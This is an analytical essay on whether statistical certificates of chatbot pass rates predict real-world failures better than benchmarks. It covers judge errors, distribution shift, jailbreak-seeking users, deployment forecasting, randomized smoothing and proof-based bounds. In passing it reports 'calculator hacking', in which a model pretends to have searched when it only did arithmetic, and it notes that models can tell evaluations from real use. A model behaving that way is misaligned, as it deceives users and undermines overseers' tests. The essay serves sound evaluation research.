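Suppose a developer certifies that a chatbot's pass rate is at least 0.93 and then releases it. The certificate bounds how often one judge will pass the chatbot's answers to prompts from one sampler, but the developer wants to know how often the chatbot will fail its users. The certified pass rate can differ from the pass rate in real use because the judge makes mistakes, because users send prompts that the sampler rarely or never produces, and because some users deliberately look for failures. A benchmark score has the same three problems, so a certificate is more informative about real use only if it handles at least one of them better.

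### Errors by the judge

Let θ be the true failure rate, meaning the share of answers that a careful person would call failures. Suppose the judge catches a share s of these real failures and wrongly flags a share f of the good answers. The judge then marks this share of all answers as failures:

marked failure rate = s·θ + f·(1 − θ)

As long as s is larger than f, the evaluator can solve for the true rate:

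θ = (marked failure rate − f) / (s − f)

A certificate bounds only the pass rate as marked by the judge. If the judge catches 70% of real failures and never flags a good answer, a certified pass rate of at least 93% means the judge fails at most 7% of answers. The true failure rate is then at most 0.07/0.7, or 10%, so the true pass rate is at least 90%.

The detector in the bias study did worse than this. Chaudhary and colleagues had three people rate each of 490 pairs of answers and took the majority view as correct. The detector agreed with the raters on 76% of the pairs, and most of its errors were failures to detect bias. When it flagged a pair as biased, the raters agreed 93% of the time, but it caught only half of the pairs they considered biased. These figures imply that the raters saw bias in about 45% of the pairs and that the detector wrongly flagged about 3% of the others.

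The table shows the true failure rates that are consistent with two certificates, each from 50 draws, under different assumptions about the judge.

| Judge | 50 passes out of 50 | 46 passes out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0–7% | 2–19% |
| Catches 70%, no false alarms | 0–10% | 3–27% |
| Catches 50%, no false alarms | 0–14% | 4–38% |
| Catches 50%, flags 3% of good answers | 0–9% | 0–35% |

The last row looks better than the one above it because some of the flagged answers were fine. But an evaluator can't assume a 3% false-alarm rate. At most about 0.4% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pairs were flagged in the random-string test, so the false-alarm rate there was far below 3%. The correction needs values of s and f for the model and prompts under test, which a human study of other answers may not supply.

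Chaudhary and colleagues say that their bounds are probably too high because the detector misses so much bias. They also suggest that combining many observations often smooths out the detector's inaccuracies. That works for errors that are equally likely to go either way, but a detector that misses half of all biased answers will still miss about half after a million draws, and the interval will narrow around the wrong number.

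Evaluators can measure the judge's errors and include them in the bound. The human study contained roughly 220 pairs that the raters considered biased, which puts s, the share of real failures the judge flags, at 0.43 or more. Fifty answers with no flags put the rate of flagged answers at 7.1% or less. Each bound has 97.5% confidence, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence. If the evaluator cautiously treats every flagged answer as a real failure, the true failure rate is at most 0.071/0.43, or about 17%, and the certified pass rate falls from 0.93 to 0.83.

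Another option is to certify the judge. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, do this for safety classifiers that mark a fixed model's answers as safe or unsafe. Their bound takes the classifier's error rate on labelled examples and adds a penalty for the complexity of its training adjustments. On BeaverTails, a dataset with about 300,000 examples, their most compact method gave certified error rates of at most 17% to 23%. The judge either marks a real failure as unsafe or makes an error by missing it, so the true failure rate cannot exceed the rate of answers marked unsafe plus the judge's error rate. If these rates are 7% and 17%, the true failure rate could be as high as 24%. This limit holds only if the certificates for the two rates cover the same model and the same prompts.

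All of these corrections apply equally to a benchmark score, so certificates and benchmarks share this gap.

### Prompts that the sampler does not produce

A certificate applies to the population that the evaluator declared. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) measures what can happen when a limit set on one population is applied to another. It tests certified deferral, a related guarantee, rather than a certificate for a prompt distribution. Small open models answered multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence in each answer. The system gave the answer itself if the confidence reached a threshold and otherwise passed the question to a person. Shen used 200 questions and the exact method to certify thresholds at which at most 20% of the system's own answers would be wrong.

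Shen then applied thresholds from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, to TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to invite common misconceptions. All five models in this test exceeded the 20% limit.

| Model | Earned a certificate on ARC | Error rate on TruthfulQA with the ARC threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Yes | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 30.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | No | 32.6% |
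| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 49.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | No | 50.6% |

The largest overshoots, about 30 percentage points, came from models that were not certified on ARC, so they are weak evidence against certification. The two certified models overshot by 1.3 and 10.8 points.

A benchmark score would have misled a developer in the same way. Qwen2.5 7B answered 87.9% of the ARC questions correctly but only 69.2% of those in TruthfulQA. The model was confident enough on TruthfulQA that 99.8% of its answers cleared the threshold, so the system's error rate was almost the same as the model's own error rate on this harder test.

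Defenders of certification reply that a certificate comes with explicit conditions, so an evaluator can see when they don't match real use and compute a new certificate. Shen calls the certificate "void under distribution shift". Lamb and colleagues list what must stay fixed between certification and use, including the model's weights, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the distribution of prompts, and require a new certificate when any of these changes.

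Shen's results partly support this reply. With 200 TruthfulQA questions, the same procedure certified Qwen2.5 14B to answer on its own only when it was most confident. The model answered 44% of the test questions and got 14% of those wrong, within the limit. Qwen2.5 7B received no certificate for TruthfulQA, so a developer who recomputed would have known not to let it answer alone.

Recomputing requires a sample from the new population, however, which a developer may not have before release and outsiders may never have. OpenAI explains on its alignment blog that real conversations are private, so outside evaluators generally cannot see them. An evaluator who doesn't know what users send may not be able to tell how far a specification is from real use, even after reading it carefully.

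A stated distribution, unlike a hand-picked list, can be used to bound the failure rate in use. If no prompt is more than c times as likely to come from a user as from the sampler, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate under the sampler, because each prompt's contribution to the rate can grow at most c-fold. In the earlier pool of 10,000 questions, 10% are hard and the model's failure rate is 5.9%. If 30% of users' questions are hard, c is 3 and the bound is 17.7%, while the actual failure rate would be 15.7%.

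The calculation fails if users send anything that the sampler never draws, because no finite c exists. Engineers deal with a similar problem by declaring an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which a system may run. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI agents check that they are inside this domain before they act, and treats guarantees as invalid outside it. That check would not be enough for a pass rate. In the example, every question that users ask is in the pool, but the failure rate still rises from 5.9% to 15.7% because the mix has changed. Bensalem and colleagues list drift during deployment as an open problem.

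A flaw in a specification may also make its result uninformative about any real use, as the empty roads did in the driving specification. Shen found another such flaw in the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where the correct option came first in all 817 questions. A program that always chose the first option would have scored 100%, and a certificate based on random draws from those questions would have confirmed that score. After Shen shuffled the options, the same program scored 24.8%.

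Certification therefore exposes the gap between the specified population and real use, but does not close it. This mainly helps people who can compare the specification with real traffic, usually the model's developers.

### Users who look for failures

In the bias study, Mistral 7B gave very few biased answers with random strings in front of the prompts, but mostly biased ones with a well-known jailbreak. The results are compatible because the random-string result is an average over strings that hardly anyone would choose, while people chose the jailbreak because it works.

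Chaudhary and colleagues point out that their random sampler can produce any string of 100 tokens, including undiscovered jailbreaks. But Mistral 7B has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so the chance of drawing any particular string is about 1 in 10^450. A single string, however harmful, therefore has no measurable effect on the average, even though an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

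Attackers don't need to be clever if they can keep trying. If a model fails on 1% of the sampler's prompts, a person who draws 300 of them has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A certified pass rate of 0.99 is reassuring about a single attempt by someone who isn't selecting prompts, but it gives little assurance about repeated attempts.

Benchmarks of known attacks have the opposite weakness, since they test strings that work but leave out those that attackers haven't found yet. Which method reveals more depends on the prompts, as the bias study's mixed results illustrate.

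An evaluator can include an attacker in the specification by using an automated attack as the sampler. Wang and colleagues' adaptive sampler, which reacts to the model's refusals, is a simple version. The interval then bounds how often that attack succeeds within the allowed number of turns, but a better attack could succeed more often. Randomized smoothing, a technique for classifiers, uses an average over random noise to limit what an attacker can achieve, but only for small changes to a given input. Neither certificates nor benchmarks provide such a limit for open-ended attacks on a chatbot.

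### Forecasts checked after release

For ordinary users, the average failure rate does matter, and evaluators can use it to estimate the number of incidents. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does this by multiplying the number of queries by the estimated failure rate, and shows that the result depends on what counts as a failure. The method also requires the test prompts to resemble real queries. Even then, a certificate from 50 clean answers is consistent with anywhere from 0 to 71,000 failures per million queries.

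The best evidence on whether such estimates come true is from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often new models in the GPT-5 series would misbehave in ChatGPT, then compared the forecasts with what happened. They picked random messages from anonymized conversations with the previous model and had the new model answer each one, given the conversation up to that point. Other models checked these answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about a tool, and checked real conversations in the same way after release.

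This has the main parts of a certificate, namely a stated population, random draws from it and a fixed judge, though the researchers don't call it certification. They also had something like a benchmark to compare it with, OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts in nine categories of disallowed content that had previously made models misbehave.

The simulation, which used a random sample, predicted better than the curated prompts whether a type of content would become more or less common. Across three releases, 13 category rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of them and the curated prompts for seven. In the five cases where only one method was right, it was always the simulation. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this would be about 1 in 32. Three of the five cases concerned extremist content, on which the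 curated prompts had produced no failures from any model and so predicted no change.

The evidence on the size of the rates is less favourable. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's estimates were better than those based on the curated prompts in 6 of 9 categories. But the simulation did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. It beat this assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't tell before release which rates will change that much, so the good results in the first group are hard to use.

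The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, but these did not significantly outperform either alternative. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release, before looking at the outcomes. Because the final figures include corrections made after they had seen the outcomes, Williams and colleagues don't treat the remaining advantage over the curated prompts as confirmed.

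The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the observed rate was 35.2. A confidence interval would not have included the observed rate. If an evaluator had found two cases in 100,000 simulated answers, the exact interval would have been 0.2 to 7.2 per 100,000, and the observed rate was about five times the upper end.

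The researchers traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product. To rule out the prompts as the cause, they ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and compared the results with its real answers, and differences remained. They estimate that if the simulation had matched the product perfectly, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. A certificate can be wrong for the same reason whenever the model is tested with different tools or software from the ones users get.

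Rates also changed while a model was in use. For the typical category, they varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although system prompt updates may explain some of the variation within a deployment. An evaluator who relies on recomputing certificates may have to recompute them repeatedly for the same model.

Another disadvantage of artificial prompts is that a model may detect the test and behave differently. When Williams and colleagues had a model judge whether transcripts came from evaluations, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones. The researchers did not test samplers like those in the certification studies, but a prompt that begins with 100 random tokens looks little like ordinary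 use.

One part of the study comes close to a certificate for real traffic. The researchers searched about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. A kind that occurred in 0.003% of answers would appear about 20 times on average in a sample that size, with only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They could therefore rule out new kinds above that frequency with 95% confidence, assuming that at most ten existed and that their search would catch any that appeared at least ten times. The second assumption has little evidence behind it, since the search method had been shown to find only one new behaviour, calculator hacking. A sample this size also provides little information about a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations.

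Outside evaluators can do some of this with public data. The researchers repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. A certificate maker could declare WildChat as the population and get an interval for real conversations, though with older models.

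### What a direct comparison would require

No published study appears to have tested whether certificates or benchmark scores better predict failure rates after release. The closest is Li and Long (2026), *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, which compares intervals on held-out questions. Li and Long tried many ways of running a model, such as different prompts and numbers of attempts, and picked the best one from its results on calibration questions. The usual error bars don't account for this choice. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the upper limits of nominal 95% error bars fell below the error rate on the remaining questions in up to 22.5% of random splits, while the upper limits from the certificate never did.

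The certificate was also very conservative. In one run, its upper bound on the error rate was 10.9%, while the rate on held-out questions was 3.9%. Because all the questions came from the same benchmark, the experiment shows that the certificate handles selection properly, but not that it predicts real use.

A study of real use would have to start before several models were released. For each kind of failure, the evaluators would register four forecasts:

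- the failure rate on prompts from a certificate maker's sampler
- the failure rate on a fixed benchmark
- the failure rate on a random sample of recent conversations
- the previous model's observed rate

The evaluators would use the same judge and the same number of answers for the first three, and compute both the exact interval and the usual error bar for each. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether an advantage came from the prompts or the formula. Attack prompts produce far more failures than ordinary use does, so the evaluators would also need earlier models' results to convert test scores into expected failure rates in ordinary use, as Williams and colleagues did for the curated prompts.

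After release, they would draw real conversations at random, apply the same judge, and have people check a sample of its decisions. They could then measure how often each forecast got the direction of change right, how far off it was, and how often the observed rate fell inside the interval.

The study would have to be large. At 35 failures per 100,000 answers, 50,000 sampled answers would include about 18 failures, enough to estimate the rate within a factor of about 1.7. If certificates predicted the direction of change correctly 90% of the time and benchmarks 70%, the study would need about 60 changed failure rates for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Williams and colleagues had 13 in their comparison with the curated prompts.

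## What a proof provides that sampling does not

Even if a sampler matched real use perfectly, its certificate would describe an average over prompts and would have a small chance of being wrong. A proof that covers every input in a set has neither limitation. Two other methods fall between sampling and proof, and the table compares all four.

| Guarantee | What it establishes | Inputs covered | Chance of error from sampling |
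|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case proof | The network's output has a stated property | Every input in a stated region | None |
| Randomized smoothing | A classifier that averages over random noise keeps its label | Every input within a calculated distance of one tested input | Set by the evaluator, for example 1% per input |
| Sound bound on one prompt | The probability of a passing answer lies between two numbers | One prompt, with all its possible answers | None |
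| Prompt-distribution certificate | The pass rate lies between two numbers | The sampler's prompts, on average | Set by the evaluator, usually 5% |

Sampling carries a chance of error that a proof does not, but this is the less important difference because evaluators can easily shrink it. Fifty answers without a failure give a lower bound of 0.93 on the pass rate at the usual confidence level, and about 190 give the same bound with a one-in-a-million chance of error. But however many answers evaluators sample, the bound applies only to the average over the sampler's prompts, not to each prompt.

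### Proving a property for every input

A verifier handles a whole set of inputs in one calculation. For example, a tiny network might take two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. One unit outputs x − y, or 0 if that is negative. Another unit does the same with y − x, and the network adds the two results. Each unit's output must lie between 0 and 1, so the sum can't exceed 2 for any of the infinitely many possible inputs.

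The bound of 2 is valid but loose. The two units are never positive together, so the true maximum is 1. To prove that the sum stays below 1.5, the verifier has to treat x ≥ y and x < y as separate cases. In each case one unit outputs 0 and the other at most 1, so the sum is at most 1. In a large network, every such unit can double the number of cases, and a verifier that doesn't split into cases gets looser bounds with each layer. This is a large part of why existing verifiers don't scale to language models.

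When a proof does succeed, no attacker can find a counterexample inside the region, however long they search.

### From a sample to a radius

Randomized smoothing also relies on sampling and the exact interval, but it ends with a statement about every input in a region. For an image classifier, it works like this:

1. The evaluator adds random noise to every pixel of an image, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and classifies the noisy copy. She repeats this many times.
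2. She counts how often the most common label comes up and uses the exact interval to calculate a lower bound, p, on its probability.
3. She replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one, which always gives the label that is most likely under this noise.
4. She applies a theorem that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original.

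Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 0.64. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

To see why the theorem holds, picture the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the image. The evaluator knows that at least 90% of the cloud gets the right label, but not where the other 10% lies. An attacker who alters the image moves the centre of the cloud without changing its shape. In the worst case, all the wrong labels lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the move. A bell curve has 10% of its probability beyond 1.28 standard deviations, so the boundary is 0.64 from the centre. After any shorter move, more than half of the cloud is still on the right side. In general, after a move of distance d, the probability of the right label is at least

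Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve below z. Setting this equal to one half gives the radius.

Suppose an evaluator classifies only 50 noisy copies of an input and all of them get the right label. The lower end of the exact interval is 0.929, which the theorem converts into a radius of about 0.73. A prompt-distribution certificate with 50 clean answers has the same lower end, but no theorem converts it into a further guarantee.

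The theorem works for smoothing because the noise is part of the system that people use. An attacker's image also gets random noise before classification, so the distribution of its noisy copies overlaps the original image's distribution by a known amount. A chatbot receives a user's prompt as written, so there is no such overlap to support a certified pass rate.

The guarantee from smoothing applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original, and the smoothed classifier has to process many noisy copies of the input for each decision.

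### A million samples for each prompt

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) apply smoothing to text in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. They certify a safety detector, a model that flags harmful requests before a chatbot answers them. They built it by changing GPT-4o's system prompt. Small amounts of noise can't be added to words, so they give each token a 10% chance of being replaced with a random one. The radius is the number of tokens an attacker can replace without escaping the detector.

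The test used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, with one million noisy copies of each. At 99% confidence per request, the average radius was 2.02 tokens.

The arithmetic is easier to follow if their noise blanks out tokens instead of replacing them. If an attacker changes d tokens, the original and altered requests produce the same noisy copies only when the noise blanks out all d of them. If each token has a 10% chance of being blanked out, this happens 10% of the time for one changed token, 1% for two and 0.01% for four. So even if the detector flags every noisy copy of the original request, it is guaranteed to flag only 0.01% of the noisy copies of a request with four changed tokens.

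The certificate can still extend to four tokens because the threshold is extremely low. The smoothed detector counts a request as harmful if the probability of a flag is at least 0.0046%. When Chen and colleagues tried a threshold of 10%, the average radius fell to zero. A request at the original threshold would trigger about one flag in 22,000 noisy copies, so a company running this detector would need to check very many copies of every message. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold so that it worked on a set of harmless prompts, and they don't treat the result as an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate.

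The low threshold is also why the evaluator uses a million samples. If the detector flags all one million copies, the 99% lower bound on its flag rate is 0.00046 percentage points short of 100%, and the evaluator must subtract this shortfall from the guaranteed rate. With 10,000 copies the shortfall is 0.046 points, which is more than the 0.01% it would be subtracted from after four changes. In a comparison of six configurations, reducing the copies from a million to 10,000 cut the average radius for blanked-out tokens from 1.64 to 1.39.

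A radius of two tokens is small, but a much larger one might be undesirable. Changing a few words can make a harmful request harmless, and Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that, on average, the harmful meaning of these requests survives any change of 2.12 tokens. A detector with a far larger radius would have to flag some harmless text.

The guarantee covers the detector, not the chatbot's answers, and it doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request. For attacks that add text at the end, a detector built from Llama 3 8B had an average certified radius of 6.41 tokens in a padded area after the request, while the attacks in the experiments used 20 tokens. The 99% confidence applies to each request separately, so the chance that all 50 certificates are correct could be as low as about 60%.

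### Why sampling gives a lower bound of zero

Smoothing and prompt-distribution certificates treat the model as a black box. An evaluator with access to the model's next-token probabilities can calculate some quantities that other evaluators have to estimate.

The possible answers to a prompt form a tree. Each possible first token is a branch, each possible second token is a branch of that branch, and so on until the model ends its answer. The model computes a probability for every branch, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that answer. The probability of a harmful answer is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful paths. Adding them all up is impossible in practice, since a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has more than 10^650 possible answers of 128 tokens.

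Sampling picks random paths through the tree, which works badly when harmful answers are rare. If none of the sampled answers is harmful, the lower bound on the harm rate is zero, because a model that never gives harmful answers could have produced the same sample. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* shows this for small open models with four prompts that ask for dangerous or illegal help. A limit of about 1,000 tokens per setting allowed only about 11 to 95 sampled answers. None was harmful, so the exact interval always started at zero, and its upper end ranged from 4% to 28%.

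They then spent the same budget on searching the tree. Their method maintains a list of partial answers and repeats the following steps:

1. It picks the partial answer with the highest score. The score combines the answer's probability with a measure of how closely the model's internal activations resemble those for harmful answers. The researchers obtain this measure by comparing 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers.
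2. It asks the model for the 10 or 20 most likely next tokens and extends the partial answer with each.
3. A judge checks each extended answer. If it is already harmful, the method adds its probability to a running total and doesn't extend it further, since an answer that has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows.

The running total is a sound lower bound on the probability of harm, because the method only adds the probability of harmful answers it has found. A score that guides the search poorly makes it slower but does not make the bound wrong.

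The bound was above zero in 38 of 40 settings, but the highest was about 1.3 in a million. At that rate, an evaluator would need about 750,000 samples on average to see one harmful answer. In one case, the search found a problem that ordinary sampling would almost never have revealed. An odd token, "IAA", was among the model's ten most likely choices and led to harmful answers whenever it was chosen.

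The proof still leaves the rate almost unknown. For the prompt with the highest bound, the sampled upper limit was 10%, so the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 750,000 to one in ten. Searching for harmful answers can never show that a model is safe, because the ones it misses may be common. For three of the four prompts, the judge only checked for words on a short list, so those bounds describe how likely the model is to use one of them.

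### Bounds from both sides

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes an upper bound as well by tracking the probability of answers known to pass, answers known to fail, and answers the verifier hasn't decided yet. These add up to 1, so the probability of a passing answer is at least the first and at most the first plus the third.

The paper illustrates this with a toy model that writes computer commands. A command fails if it contains "rm", which deletes files, or either of two other forbidden strings. At each step, the verifier takes the most likely complete or partial answer that it hasn't yet resolved. If the answer is complete, the judge marks it as passing or failing. If it is partial, the model runs once, in what is called a forward pass, to give the probability of every possible next token.

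| Forward passes so far | Latest answer judged | Probability | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | – | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | "ls -la" passes | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 3 | "ls" passes | 0.18 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 7 | "echo ~" passes | 0.10 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 8 | "rm -rf /home" fails | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.91 |

The verifier then stops because no unresolved item has a probability above 0.08, this example's tolerance. The gap of 0.33 between the bounds is the total probability of the unresolved items. If the judge could reject partial answers, the verifier could have ruled out "rm" as soon as it appeared, and the upper bound would have been 0.83.

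Wadhwa and colleagues prove that always expanding the most likely partial answer reaches any tolerance in the fewest forward passes. Adding a token can never make an answer more probable, so every verifier has to expand every partial answer whose probability is above the tolerance, and this rule expands only those. For real vocabularies, BEAVER drops the least likely tokens to save memory and counts their probability as undecided, which keeps the bounds sound.

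The experiments covered five open models from 2024 and 2025, with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, on private email addresses, insecure code and toxic language. Each task had 300 prompts, all with instructions designed to provoke a failure. A prompt was certified as risky if the probability of a passing answer was provably below 0.9, and as safe if it was provably at least 0.9. The table gives the results for toxic language.

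| Model | Average bounds on a non-toxic answer | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.68–0.91 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.57–0.79 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.00–0.39 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.03–0.32 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.02–0.24 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. On this task, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method did, and the sampling method used 4.4 times as many forward passes. On insecure code, BEAVER certified 1.2 times as many. On email addresses, the two methods classified the prompts almost identically, but sampling needed 13 times as many forward passes.

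The sampling method in this comparison is unusual because it also proves its bounds. It draws answers at random and adds up the exact probabilities of the different answers it has seen. When there are thousands of possible answers, each adds very little. An ordinary exact interval needs much less computation to identify the worst prompts. If one of ten sampled answers is non-toxic, the interval's upper end is 0.45, well below the threshold of 0.9. Ten answers of at most 32 tokens take no more than 320 forward passes, compared with BEAVER's average of 538 on toxic language. The 7.6 figure is therefore not an advantage over the kind of sampling that certificate makers use. BEAVER's advantage over an exact interval is that its verdict on a prompt can't be wrong because of an unlucky sample.

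The proven bounds are also not always tighter than sampled intervals. With a tolerance of 0.0001, BEAVER used about 6,100 forward passes per prompt on insecure code for Qwen3 4B and left an average gap of 0.15 between its upper and lower bounds. The same number of passes would produce at least 190 sampled answers, and an exact interval from 190 answers is never wider than about 0.15. The interval would be much narrower for a prompt on which the model almost never fails.

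Wadhwa and colleagues also implemented the search for harmful answers from *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* and ran it with the same budget per prompt. On the first 50 toxic-language prompts, it certified 6 as risky for Qwen3 4B and 20 for Gemma, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47. The test favours BEAVER, because a prompt counts as risky only if the failure rate is above 10%, and the other method is designed to find far rarer failures.

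BEAVER's guarantees require access to the model's next-token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on models that companies offer only through an online service. They also require a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same answer. The answers in these experiments were at most 32 tokens long, and longer answers take more computation. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, the researchers sampled 50 chains of reasoning per prompt and applied BEAVER only to the short answer after each chain.

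### Sampled prompts with proved answers

BEAVER covers one prompt at a time, but an evaluator can run it on a sample of prompts. The exact interval then bounds the share of prompts that BEAVER certifies as risky. For email addresses, Wadhwa and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in their distribution are risky for each of the five models. For toxic language, the lower ends range from 14% for Qwen3 4B to 90% for Gemma. The upper ends of these intervals don't limit the true share of risky prompts, because some undecided prompts may be risky too.

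Chaudhary and colleagues used an earlier version of BEAVER in a similar way in the Lumos privacy experiment. They took ten base prompts from a collection of Enron emails. Each base prompt lists several people with their email addresses, then asks the model for another named person's address. The researchers put 50 random jailbreak prefixes in front of each base prompt, and BEAVER bounded the probability that the model would not reveal a private address. These bounds are numbers between 0 and 1 instead of passes and fails, so the exact interval doesn't apply. The researchers averaged the bounds and added an empirical Bernstein margin, which is smaller when the bounds vary less.

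For comparison, they sampled one answer per prompt and computed the exact interval. The table shows these intervals next to BEAVER's averages over the ten base prompts.

| Model | BEAVER on sampled prompts | One sampled answer per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.39–0.90 | 0.94–0.99 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.52–0.76 | 0.94–0.99 |

The intervals don't overlap for either model. Chaudhary and colleagues expected plain sampling to give higher values because it used each model's default way of generating text, while BEAVER considers all possible answers.

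Suppose, for example, that the first token decides whether a model reveals an address, and that the model reveals it 20% of the time at temperature 1, the setting that leaves its probabilities unchanged. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, and the rate drops to about 6%. If the software always picks the most likely token, the rate is zero. BEAVER analyses the model at temperature 1, so it would report 20%. An evaluator who sampled with either of the other settings would report a lower figure, and both results would be correct because they describe different ways of generating text.

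Lowering the temperature can also make disclosure more likely. A model that reveals an address 80% of the time at temperature 1 would do so 94% of the time at 0.5. With identical settings, the two methods would estimate the same quantity, because sampling one answer per prompt already averages over the randomness in the answers.

Different settings could explain the gap for Llama, but the separate results for the ten base prompts make this unlikely for Qwen. On three of them, the upper bound on keeping the address private was 0.2087. That is the smallest Bernstein margin possible with 50 prompts, so BEAVER's own upper bounds must have averaged almost exactly zero. Qwen therefore revealed an address nearly every time on these three, which a lower temperature wouldn't normally change. The upper bound was 1 on the other seven, but even if Qwen never revealed an address on them, plain sampling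 over all ten should give a pass rate of about 0.7, not above 0.94. The two runs also differed in size, since 50 draws can't give a lower end of 0.94. Another difference between the runs, perhaps in the prompts or the judge, seems a more likely cause.

Qwen's headline leak rate of at least 24% is an average over ten base prompts. BEAVER proved a rate of at least 79% for three of them and nothing above zero for the other seven. The jailbreak prefixes don't appear to be responsible for Qwen's leaks. Without them, its average upper bound on the probability of not leaking was still 0.76, with the same three base prompts at 0.2087. Llama's average upper bound without the prefixes was 1.00, so the prefixes exposed leaks that BEAVER could prove only in Llama.

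### Which of these are verification

Under a strict definition, verification means proving that a property holds for every member of a stated set, with no chance of error from sampling. Worst-case proofs meet this definition. So do BEAVER's bounds, although they cover only the possible answers to a single prompt. They are only as reliable as the probabilities the model's software reports, which Wadhwa and colleagues say vary slightly from run to run. The search for rare harmful answers also meets the definition, but only as proof that the model's harm rate is at least a certain amount.

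Smoothing fails the strict definition because it has a 1% chance of error per prompt, but its conclusion covers every input in a region, as a worst-case proof does. It would be a full proof if the evaluator could calculate the probability p exactly. A slightly looser definition, which allows a stated chance of error but still requires a claim about every input in a set, would include smoothing. Wadhwa and colleagues seem to use this looser definition. They list smoothing among the methods for verifying neural networks, describing its guarantees as "probabilistic guarantees", and discuss the certificates for bias, reading comprehension and harmful conversations separately, under statistical certification. Singh, who promotes certificates as formal verification, is a co-author of the paper.

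Prompt-distribution certificates count as verification only under an even looser definition, which accepts any result if a theorem limits its chance of error. That definition also accepts an exact confidence interval from a randomly drawn benchmark. When evaluators run BEAVER on sampled prompts, they get strict proofs about those prompts and an ordinary statistical estimate for the rest.

The only strict proof in a certificate is the coverage theorem for the exact interval, and that theorem assumes independent draws. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* uses a program to check every step of its proofs, but it also lists independent sampling as an assumption.

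## Whether the words "certified" and "formal guarantee" are earned

Critics who accept a certificate's arithmetic can still object to the words "certified" and "formal guarantee". They may object that these words used to imply proof and are now applied to sampling, which can be checked against older papers. Or they may object that the words mislead people now, which depends on what readers believe after reading them.

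### Software that IBM certified by random testing

In 1986, Allen Currit, Michael Dyer and Harlan Mills of IBM published *Certifying the Reliability of Software*. Their procedure became part of Cleanroom, a software development method in which programmers checked their code by mathematical reasoning and did not run it. A separate team tested the program on inputs drawn at random from a distribution that described how customers would use it, and recorded how long it ran between failures.

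The programmers repaired each fault, and the certifying team fitted a simple formula to the results:

mean time to failure after n repairs = A × Bⁿ

A is the initial mean time to failure, and B is the factor by which a typical repair improves it. The customer received the program with an estimate of its reliability.

A language model certificate shares much with this procedure, including a stated population of inputs, random draws from it and an estimated rate. The word "certified" therefore has a precedent almost forty years older than the bias study. Cleanroom engineers, however, called the random testing "certification" and the reasoning about code "verification". By that convention, Singh's group may say that it certifies language models, but Singh is wrong to describe the work as formal verification.

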